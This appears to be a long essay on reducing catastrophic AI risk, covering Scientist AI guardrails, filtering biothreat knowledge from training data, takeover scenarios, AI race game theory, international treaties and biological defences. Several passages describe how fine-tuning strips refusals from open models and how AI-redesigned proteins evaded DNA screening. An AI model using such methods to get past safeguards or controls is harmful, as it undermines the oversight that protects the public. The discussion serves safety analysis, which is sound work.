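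Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and several co-authors propose a newer version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how plausible each theory is.

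Its creators also want to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, puts this chance at 0.1 per cent, while another, with a probability of 10 per cent, puts it at 30 per cent. The overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309,

or about 3 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action, even though the most likely theory says that it is safe.

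Using Scientist AIs as guardrails would be useful, but it would manage the problem of dangerous agents instead of removing it. The agents would still exist and need oversight, unlike in a world with only Scientist AIs. The design is also easy to misuse. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would bring in the most money, carry out its answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this automatically, and the combination would be an agent. Building a model without agency therefore prevents agents only if somebody also controls how people use the model.

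In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in donations, to develop Scientist AI. Scientist AI is still a research programme, and the leading AI companies continue to build agents.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a particular ability may be easier than removing agency as a whole. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. If anyone can download the model, an attacker can train it a little more so that it stops refusing.

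*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative of keeping the model from learning the knowledge at all. The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For some of them, they filtered the training text in two stages. They first used a list of keywords to pick out documents that might concern biological threats, then used a small AI model to select which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

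Filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had generally failed within a few dozen steps of such an attack. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), about as much text as 2,000 long books. To restore the knowledge, an attacker would need a large amount of text on the subject, and the skill and computing power to train the model on it.

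The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. An attacker can supply the right document, and an agent with a search engine may find it without help. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. This helped against attacks that put the information in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the documents.

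Anthropic's researchers reported a smaller effect the same year. Filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The two results come from different filters and tests. Together they show that the method can work, but they don't show how well it will work on the largest models. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data.

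O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for specific knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Deception is probably one of these tendencies, since no short list of documents teaches it. Filtering also removes some useful knowledge. A vaccine researcher may need the same facts as a terrorist, and would have to get them from another source or from a model with restricted access.

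Filtering removes the problem instead of managing it, and a developer can adopt it without anyone else's agreement. But it removes the knowledge only from that developer's models. If a rival releases an unfiltered model of equal ability, an attacker will use that one.

### How long can avoidance last?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies outcomes in a way that makes this difficulty clearer. He is concerned that superintelligent agents that make long-term plans might take power against the wishes and interests of the people who made them.

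| Outcome | Does anyone build superintelligent agents? | What happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | No AI takes over; people may or may not get the main benefits of superintelligent AI in another way |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No AI takes over, but people may lose most of the benefits |
| Solving the problem | Yes | No AI takes over, and people get the main benefits, some of them from the agents |
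| Failing | Usually yes | AI takes over |

Carlsmith would consider the problem solved if people kept AI agents under control and still got useful work from them, even if the agents did not have human values. People might also avoid the problem and still get many of the benefits by using large numbers of fast AI systems only somewhat cleverer than themselves, which he thinks would probably be much safer.

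His classification also shows the weakness of relying on avoidance. Until someone builds a superintelligent agent, the world avoids the problem without doing anything, but this lasts only until somebody decides to build one. If the chance of that is 5 per cent a year, avoidance has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. At 20 per cent a year, it has about a 33 per cent chance of lasting even five. Avoidance must therefore include a way to stop everyone from building such agents, or give people enough time to learn how to handle them.

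The recent history of AI agents is discouraging on this point. The chatbots of 2022 were quite close to oracles, since they did little except answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and 16 days later a programmer published Auto-GPT, which ran the model in a loop so that it could set and carry out its own tasks. Auto-GPT worked badly, but the large companies soon built better versions. In early 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could operate a web browser, and Anthropic released one that could write and run code. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calculated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. Agents have improved faster since then. By the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling them, much as Branwen had predicted.

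Defenders of avoidance can reply that today's agents don't show it has already failed. Carlsmith's category is superintelligent agents, and an agent that spends a day correcting a company's software is not one. It has a limited task and stops when finished, so Drexler could count it as a service. On this view, developers have adopted some agency where it is profitable and can still decline to build systems with broad authority and goals that last for years. This reply is fair, but it is less reassuring about the future, because customers are paying for longer tasks and less supervision, and each step in that direction is small.

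A stronger reply is that partial removal still helps. Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas" and did not expect to abolish hazardous chemicals, but a factory that halves its stock of them is safer even if it cannot get to zero. Similarly, a system that translates documents or predicts the shapes of proteins does not need goals of its own, and a developer who leaves them out has one fewer agent to guard. Even temporary avoidance is useful because it gives researchers time to learn to control agents. If AI without agency can help them do that, developers would not have to avoid agents forever.

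Defenders of removal can also point out that management is no more certain to last. A list of forbidden behaviours may fail when a system becomes more capable, and a human overseer may not keep up with it. A fair comparison of the two strategies would include both how long each is likely to last and how bad its failure would be.

The reversible refrigerator door was better for General Electric and its customers, so neither had a reason to go back to fixed doors, and the company did not have to forbid anyone from making them. But an AI system without agency is less useful than an agent for many jobs, so a developer who chooses it incurs a safety tax. Some buyers may accept this in medicine or government, where mistakes have serious consequences. Elsewhere the design will stay in use only if it becomes as useful as an agent, or if something stops competitors from selling agents. A law could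 stop them within one country, but stopping them across countries would probably take an agreement, which is the mirroring remedy for a race.

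## Does an AI race require an agreement?

A developer that accepts extra expense or delay to make its AI safer may lose business to competitors that don't. An agreement would remove this disadvantage by requiring all developers to do the same. But developers may take care even without an agreement if rushing would gain them little.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful and rushing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first.

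| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by taking care. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They each end up with 1 when both could have had 3 by taking care, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

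Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies in this position may keep cutting their safety work until winning is barely worth the risk. By their rule, care is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where p is the chance that the other company is careful. The payoffs are a if both are careful, b for a company that is careful alone, c for one that rushes alone, and d if both rush. In the table, care is worth 3p and rushing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Rushing is ahead by 1 whatever p is, so more trust makes no difference. An agreement with a penalty does, because care becomes the better choice for both if anyone who rushes loses more than 1.

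Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same numbers for two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. They first give each state 2 if both race, then lower this to 1 because racing makes a catastrophe more likely. One of their reasons is that a race weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a developer if the race keeps it from stopping when it finds one.

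### When care pays without an agreement

Rushing increases the danger for everyone and gives the developer that rushes a lead, and the payoffs of 4 and 0 combine these two effects. Suppose the added danger from each developer that rushes lowers both payoffs by 1, and a developer that rushes alone also takes business worth L from its careful rival. The developer that rushes alone then gets 2 + L, and its rival gets 2 − L. In the first table, L is 2.

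Whatever the other developer does, rushing adds L to a developer's payoff and subtracts 1. Rushing is therefore the dominant strategy if L is more than 1, and taking care is dominant if L is less than 1.

The size of L depends on the safety tax. If careful development takes an extra year, a developer that rushes has the market to itself for a year. If better tools cut the delay to two weeks, the lead is worth much less. With L at 0.5, the game looks like this:

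| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A rushes** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Being careful is now each developer's best choice whatever the other does, so neither needs a promise from the other. For this to hold, the payoff for rushing alone has to fall below 3, and the payoff for being careful alone has to rise above 1.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make only the first change. They lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because they doubt that a lead in AI would let one state dominate the others. Rivals could steal the leader's model, for instance. They also raise the payoff for mutual care to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own. A careful state facing a racer still gets 0. By Askell and colleagues' rule, care is then better when 5p > 3p + (1 − p), or when p is above one in three. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can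 catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. An agreement in a stag hunt has to convince each side that the other will probably be careful, but it doesn't have to punish anyone.

Regulation, liability and customers can also change the payoffs, as cheaper safety methods do. Drug companies gain by being first, but Askell and colleagues think that these three pressures stop them from lowering their safety standards to compete. A government can impose regulation and liability on its own companies without a treaty. The pressures are weaker for AI, because customers cannot judge how safe a model is and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Companies can also move to a country with looser rules.

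The payoffs in these tables leave out harm to anyone but the developers. If rushing harms a developer by 1 and the public by 10, a lead worth 2 is still enough to make the developer rush. More competitors make this worse. With ten developers and the same total danger, each one that rushes adds only 0.2 to the danger it faces, so even a lead worth 0.3 gives it a reason to rush.

### Which safety measures need everyone?

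Safety from a dangerous AI is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. In his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how many countries must help supply them and what those countries must do. The last column of the table applies his types to AI.

| Type | What success depends on | Example | Possible AI measure |
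|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable contributor | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a cheap alignment method and publishing it |
| Weakest link | Every country, including the least able | Eradicating smallpox | Preventing anyone from building an AI that nobody can control |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all contributions | Limiting climate change | Repairing flaws in the world's software |
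| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something they may want to do | The ban on biological weapons | Keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | International time | A common format for reporting AI incidents |

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett's commentary in *Resources*, explains why the type of public good matters. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, a single country would have enough reason to pay to deflect it, and the only real constraint would be whether engineers could do it. Slowing climate change is much harder because each country prefers to let others act. *Why Cooperate?*, a book review by Anomaly (2009), adds that even a single best effort may be underfunded, since every country that could pay would rather another one did.

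Alignment research could be a single-best-effort problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligent AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

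These locks did not make the weapons less useful to the governments that owned them. An alignment method that made a model slower or less capable would be harder to spread, and Rendall and colleagues accept that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. One team would still be enough to discover the method, but every developer would have to use it to protect the world. This is a weakest-link problem, because the developers who most needed the method might be the least likely to adopt it.

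A weakest link also changes the race game. So far, each developer that rushed added 1 to the danger. Suppose instead that one careless developer can do all the damage, so any rushing lowers both developers' payoffs by 2. With a lead worth 0.5, a developer that rushes alone gets 1.5 and its careful rival gets 0.5. If its rival is careful, a developer still does better by being careful too, getting 3 instead of 1.5. But if its rival rushes, it now does better by rushing, getting 1 instead of 0.5. The game is a stag hunt again, so cheaper safety methods are not enough unless each developer also expects the other to use them.

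Developers may also disagree about what is safe. If ten of them consider releasing a powerful model and nine think it too dangerous, the tenth can still release it and so decide for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

### A treaty or a defence?

Suppose a treaty would remove 90 per cent of some risk, but only if every party complies, and each complies independently with probability 0.9. With n parties, the treaty removes on average 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ of the risk. One country could instead remove 40 per cent of the risk by building a defence on its own.

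| Parties | Chance that all comply | Average share of risk the treaty removes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 66% | Treaty |
| 7 | 48% | 43% | Treaty |
| 8 | 43% | 39% | Defence |
| 10 | 35% | 31% | Defence |

The result is very sensitive to compliance. If each of ten parties complied with a probability of 0.95, the treaty would remove 54 per cent of the risk on average, far more than the defence would. The two options would remove the same amount if that probability were a little over 0.92. Nobody can estimate a government's reliability to within two or three percentage points, so a calculation like this is no basis for choosing between a ten-party treaty and a defence of this strength. It can show that a three-party treaty would still be better than the defence if each party were much less likely to comply.

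The comparison assumes that a single cheat ruins the treaty. If each party's compliance removed its own share of the risk, the treaty would remove 81 per cent of the risk on average, however many parties there were. The average would also be 81 per cent if the parties either all complied or all cheated. Real governments probably fall somewhere between acting in unison and deciding independently, because a government that sees another cheat has less reason to comply.

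The table treats the treaty as already in force, but a real one takes years to negotiate and may never come into force. If three parties have an even chance of agreeing, the average falls from 66 to 33 per cent, and the defence is better. However, an adaptive adversary may find a way around the defence. The model also leaves out what each option costs.

Most importantly, the two options can be combined. If the defence removes 40 per cent of the remaining risk, adding it raises the average reduction from 31 to 59 per cent for the ten-party treaty and from 66 to 79 per cent for the three-party treaty. As Jervis argued, a defence may also make the treaty easier to sign.

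### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to cut their production and use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that every member of the United Nations later ratified the protocol and that the world had phased out CFCs by 2010.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, meant to limit greenhouse gas emissions, did much worse. In his commentary for Resources, Barrett judged it by three tests: whether countries take part, whether they comply, and whether compliance would achieve enough. The United States stayed out, and China joined but did not have to cut its emissions. Canada exceeded its limit by more than 30 per cent and faced no real penalty. Even if the United States had joined and every party had complied, global emissions would have kept rising.

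Barrett attributes much of the difference to trade. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs and related products between members and non-members. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's models, shows how such restrictions create a tipping point. Suppose a country has 100 trading partners. Joining the treaty costs it $8 million a year, net of the gains from its own cuts, and each lost trading partner costs it $0.2 million.

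| Partners already in the treaty | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $8m + $10m = $18m | $10m |
| 70 | $8m + $6m = $14m | $14m |
| 80 | $8m + $4m = $12m | $16m |

The country does better outside the agreement when there are fewer than 70 members but inside it when there are more, and every new member then makes joining more attractive to the rest. The Kyoto Protocol had no similar incentive to join. Anomaly notes that it set limits for only the 38 wealthiest countries, leaving more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing.

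Anomaly thinks this explanation is incomplete, because CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, while clean energy was expensive. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were large enough to justify some influential states acting alone. Cheap substitutes for CFCs are equivalent to a low safety tax, so Montreal is evidence for lowering the safety tax as well as for enforcing agreements. We can't tell from one case which mattered more.

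A similar treaty for AI might let only members buy advanced chips or use the best models. The threat of exclusion would have to be believable, and it would do little against a country that could make its own chips and models. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy in a climate treaty, and he recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases. Negotiators on AI could likewise begin with the parts that are easiest to enforce.

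### Smallpox and the last country

Smallpox was killing more than a million people a year when the campaign to eradicate it began. Rich countries had mostly got rid of it, but they still had to vaccinate people in case it returned, and the vaccine was costly and sometimes dangerous. Countries could all stop vaccinating only when the disease was gone everywhere.

Barrett models this as a stag hunt. Suppose ordinary vaccination is worth 5 to a country. Eliminating smallpox at home is worth only 3 if the disease survives abroad, because the country pays more and must still keep vaccinating. If every country eliminates it, each gets 7. No country then has a reason to cheat, but none wants to make the effort if it expects another to fail.

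In practice this was harder than in the model. Brazil and many African countries at first declined to start vaccination programmes. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which compares smallpox with malaria, concludes that dedicated funding from 1967 was critical in persuading countries to do more. Some countries were willing but too poor to eliminate the disease without help. Barrett (2007) found in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the campaign struggled to raise money even though its benefits to the world were more than 400 times its costs.

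Luck may also have helped. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) suggests that smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a pause in Sudan's long civil war. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government able to help contain it. Thirty years later, Barrett doubted that the campaign could have succeeded after that government collapsed.

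In a chapter for the same task force, Barrett called smallpox and the ozone layer "relatively easy" cases. An AI race is probably harder, because a country may gain a great deal by secretly continuing to develop AI, whereas no country gained anything by keeping smallpox.

### What AI developers and governments have promised

Barrett's three tests for a treaty are useful for judging the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call therefore does poorly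 on all three tests, although shared alerts could be useful even among a few companies.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that they should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice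 of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

An incident channel is mostly a coordination problem, since each side benefits if both use it. Keeping military decisions under human control requires mutual restraint, because a state that fears losing a war may be tempted to let machines make those decisions faster. In a later set of slides, Barrett wrote that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". If he is right, the incident channel is more likely to last than the promise of human control, unless the two governments find a way to check that promise.

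Some companies have also promised to take precautions on their own. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more dangerous models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Its new policy separates the safeguards it will adopt alone from those it thinks the whole industry needs.

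Critics saw this as joining the race. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web (November 2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that the organisers also cited the February decision.

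Which side is right depends partly on which game the companies are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that pauses alone gets 0 and its rivals rush anyway, so Anthropic's argument is sound. In a stag hunt, a public promise to pause makes other companies more confident that they can safely be careful, and withdrawing the promise makes them less confident. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust between companies can lead to more distrust in this way.

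A conditional promise might avoid both problems. A company could commit to pause once its main competitors had made the same commitment and outsiders could check it. *Earth stewardship* describes how such promises could work for climate change, in which each country does its part if most others commit to do theirs. The company would not have to pause alone, and its competitors could no longer use its refusal as an excuse for their own. But a conditional promise has no effect until enough others make one, and each needs a reliable way to know that the others have paused.

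### Can one country calm a race alone?

States might race because they fear what a rival would do with a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could reduce this fear by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It focuses on preventive war, but notes that the same fear could also make rivals develop AI more recklessly. In the race game, reassurance raises a state's payoff for being careful when its rival is not, because coming second is less frightening.

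It is hard to make such a promise believable. A government could spend a large sum to show goodwill, but a government that planned to dominate its rivals would gladly spend as much to avoid a war until it was ready. A promise that becomes costly only if the government breaks it is more convincing. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it threatened another country's survival. Patell and Guest point out that the loss would have to exceed what the country could gain from overwhelming power, and that gain might be enormous. A later president might also have different aims.

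Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that nobody had retrained the models or built others in secret, so this unilateral measure has the same verification problem as a treaty.

Reassurance does not have to be perfect, though. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 30 per cent chance that the United States would destroy it. Suppose it also sees a 70 per cent chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39 per cent. The United States can prevent the attack by lowering the rival's last estimate to 60 per cent. If the rival were certain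 of the first two, the last estimate would have to fall to 30 per cent. Reassurance is therefore easier while rivals still doubt that AI will give anyone such power, which is a reason to start early.

It also matters whether the rival is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race could lead it to start racing. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others.

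### Evidence that could settle the question

Developers' own records could show how many weeks each safety measure added to a release and how many customers left during the delay. If few left, cheaper safety methods and stricter liability might be enough to make companies careful without an agreement. But these figures could go out of date quickly, because a lead of a few weeks could be worth far more once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

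Researchers also need to know how the risks from different developers combine. If most of the harm from a careless model comes from that model's own users, each careful developer makes the world safer, and partial agreements are worth having. If one uncontrolled system could endanger everyone, careful developers gain little safety until the least careful one stops. In that case, either something has to restrain that developer or defences have to protect everyone else from what it builds.

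Governments could test whether a treaty would be enforceable before they sign one. A company could agree to hide a large training run in its datacentres while inspectors from another country tried to find it. In the first game, rushing has an advantage of 1, so a penalty of 4 deters cheating only if inspectors catch more than one cheat in four. The trial would need repeating every few years, because training runs would become easier to hide if developers learned to train models with less computing power.

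## Biological threats: bans, screening and general defences

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, so its history shows how well an arms ban works when nobody can check whether countries comply. Biology also allows a comparison of two other approaches. Governments and companies can act at the source, by controlling the materials an attacker needs or keeping animal viruses away from people. They can also protect people from any germ, wherever it comes from.

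### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought such weapons were unreliable in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research a cheap way to cause mass destruction. In terms of the race game, the lead was worth less than the danger it added, so giving up the weapons was the better choice even without a Soviet promise to do the same.

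The decision probably made a treaty easier to reach. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time and did not agree to a separate ban until 1971. The Convention opened for signature in 1972. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but allows research on defence.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the military had been responsible.

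Nixon's decision made sense for the United States because the country gave up little, but it did not reassure the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty with promises about AI.

The Convention gave other countries no good way to act on their suspicions. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now. Around 2019 the Convention had three full-time staff and about $1.5 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had several hundred staff. Even a large inspectorate would struggle with Jervis's problem of attack and defence looking alike, because developing a vaccine involves much of the same work as developing a weapon.

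Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, summarise a workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, held in March 2026. The experts still thought the Convention important, but judged that it could not settle doubts about its most powerful members. Drawing on public American assessments, they thought that Russia and North Korea probably have significant stockpiles of biological weapons. They could not explain why countries and terrorists have almost never used them. The technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak, so the taboo against using them may be stronger than people assume. The Convention may have strengthened that taboo, and so done more to prevent use than possession, although a 1925 agreement had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

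### Screening orders for DNA

Many biologists buy custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) estimated that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Nobody has measured the effect on real attackers because they are too rare.

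The difficult part of Esvelt's condition is that screening must be universal. Members of an industry group already screen voluntarily and at considerable expense, which gives companies that don't screen a cost advantage. If 90 per cent of companies screen, an attacker who looks for one that doesn't has far more than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding screening. Screening is therefore a weakest-link problem, and one government cannot solve it alone.

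A government can still use its buying power. In 2024 the United States adopted a policy that researchers with federal funding should buy only from companies that screen. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, this makes it expensive for companies to stay outside the system. But in May 2025 the government ordered officials to rewrite the policy. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still found gaps in American screening rules in September 2026.

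Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so it also has to keep up with adversaries who adapt. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes research from late 2025 in which researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, and most commercial screening programs missed the results. The researchers warned the programs' makers before publishing. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigns most likely to work. This is probably the best measured result for screening, though it comes from a test of software, not from attempts to buy DNA.

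### Keeping animal viruses away from people

Most epidemics do not start with an order for DNA. According to Plowright, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological countermeasures to prevent pathogen spillover and subsequent pandemics*, pandemics almost always begin with a microbe in a wild animal. To cause one, the microbe has to get past five barriers:

1. The animal and people, or their livestock, must live near each other.
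2. The animal must be shedding the microbe, which is more likely when it is hungry or under stress.
3. People must come into contact with it.
4. It must be able to infect a human body.
5. It must spread from one person to the next.

Clearing a forest weakens the first three barriers. If it doubles the chance of getting past each, the risk rises eightfold, and restoring any one of them halves the risk again. Planners can also choose the cheapest place in the chain to act.

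The best-studied case is the Hendra virus in eastern Australia, which passes from fruit bats to horses and from horses to people, and often kills both. *Looking Left* (Reaser, Chitale and colleagues, 2024) explains that the bats once followed the flowering of forests over thousands of kilometres. After farmers and builders cleared much of the forest that flowers in winter, bats settled near horse pastures, where food was poor but reliable. When the remaining forest produces a lot of winter nectar, the bats leave the pastures in large numbers and the virus stops reaching horses. This is strong evidence about the cause, but it comes from natural variation in flowering. People are now replanting the trees, but these will take years to flower, so there are no results yet from the remedy.

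A project in Senegal measured the effect of a remedy, though for a parasite that people catch from water. Dams had cut off the river prawns that eat the snails in which the parasite develops. When researchers returned the prawns to places where people were also receiving drugs, the parasite declined and in some places disappeared.

Reaser and colleagues call preventing spillover the most cost-efficient approach to biosecurity. In 2020 the ecologist Andrew Dobson and colleagues estimated that a global programme to reduce deforestation and control the wildlife trade would cost $22 billion to $31 billion a year. That is small compared with the cost of COVID-19, but the number of pandemics it would prevent is uncertain. Landowners and ministries of environment, health and agriculture would all have to act, and the programme would not protect against a deliberate attack. Unlike screening, preventing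 spillover is an aggregate effort, so a country that protects half of its risky forests gets part of the benefit.

### Defences that work against any germ

There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and a vaccine usually protects against only one. *The four pillars*, a forum post about biodefence, cites the range of the Soviet bioweapons programme to argue that nobody can prepare separately for everything a capable attacker might try. The post instead recommends protective equipment, barriers and sterilisation in buildings, early warning, and medicines that companies can develop quickly. It prioritises airborne disease because rich countries have already removed most disease from their water but still have respiratory pandemics.

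Esvelt divides such defences into active ones, which people must choose to use, and passive ones, much as Haddon did for injuries.

Respirators, an active defence, seal against the face and filter the air the wearer breathes. Esvelt calculates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units, and that a powered respirator in perfect condition would cut this to between 1 and 6. He would give respirators first to the workers who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going. These workers make up just over 10 per cent of Americans, and buying each of them a reusable respirator at $30 would cost about $1 billion. A single government could buy and store the respirators without anyone else's agreement.

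Trials in people provide much weaker evidence for respirators and masks than the filtration figures do. In an American trial of 2,862 health workers, published in 2019, confirmed influenza was about as common among those told to wear respirators near patients (8.2 per cent a season) as among those told to wear ordinary medical masks (7.2 per cent). In a trial covering more than 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed COVID-19 with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. These trials measured the effect of offering or recommending masks, so they cannot show how well a good respirator protects someone who wears it all day in a lethal pandemic, when people would have more reason to keep it on.

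**Ventilation and filters** are passive. If an infected person adds E infectious units an hour to a room of volume V, and the system replaces or cleans the air λ times an hour, the concentration settles at

C = E / (λV).

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, recommends enough equipment to provide 2.5 extra air changes an hour in every vital workplace. In a room that already has one air change an hour, adding 2.5 would cut the concentration of airborne pathogens by 71 per cent. Employers and building owners would have to install the equipment. Esvelt warns that ventilation as good as an aircraft's, at more than 20 air changes an hour, is expensive and often noisy.

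Researchers who compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region found at least 74 per cent less COVID-19 transmission in those with mechanical ventilation. Only 316 classrooms had it, and they were not chosen at random, so their schools may have differed in other ways.

**Far-ultraviolet light** is also passive. Ceiling lamps emit wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, which kill germs in the air and on surfaces. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that it hardly gets past the outer layer of skin or the film of tears over the eye. Esvelt reports that every 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 per cent of the germs. One safety body allows 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day on the skin. Spread over eight hours, that is about 1 millijoule a minute, enough to remove 90 per cent of the germs every minute or two. Another body allows only 23 a day, at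 which the same reduction would take roughly 20 to 40 minutes. Studies of long-term safety could therefore make as much difference as better lamps.

In 2022 British researchers released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber, and five lamps kept the number in the air 98.4 per cent lower than it was with ventilation alone. This had the same effect as 184 extra air changes an hour. But Esvelt noted in the same year that nobody had tested how far such lamps reduce transmission between people.

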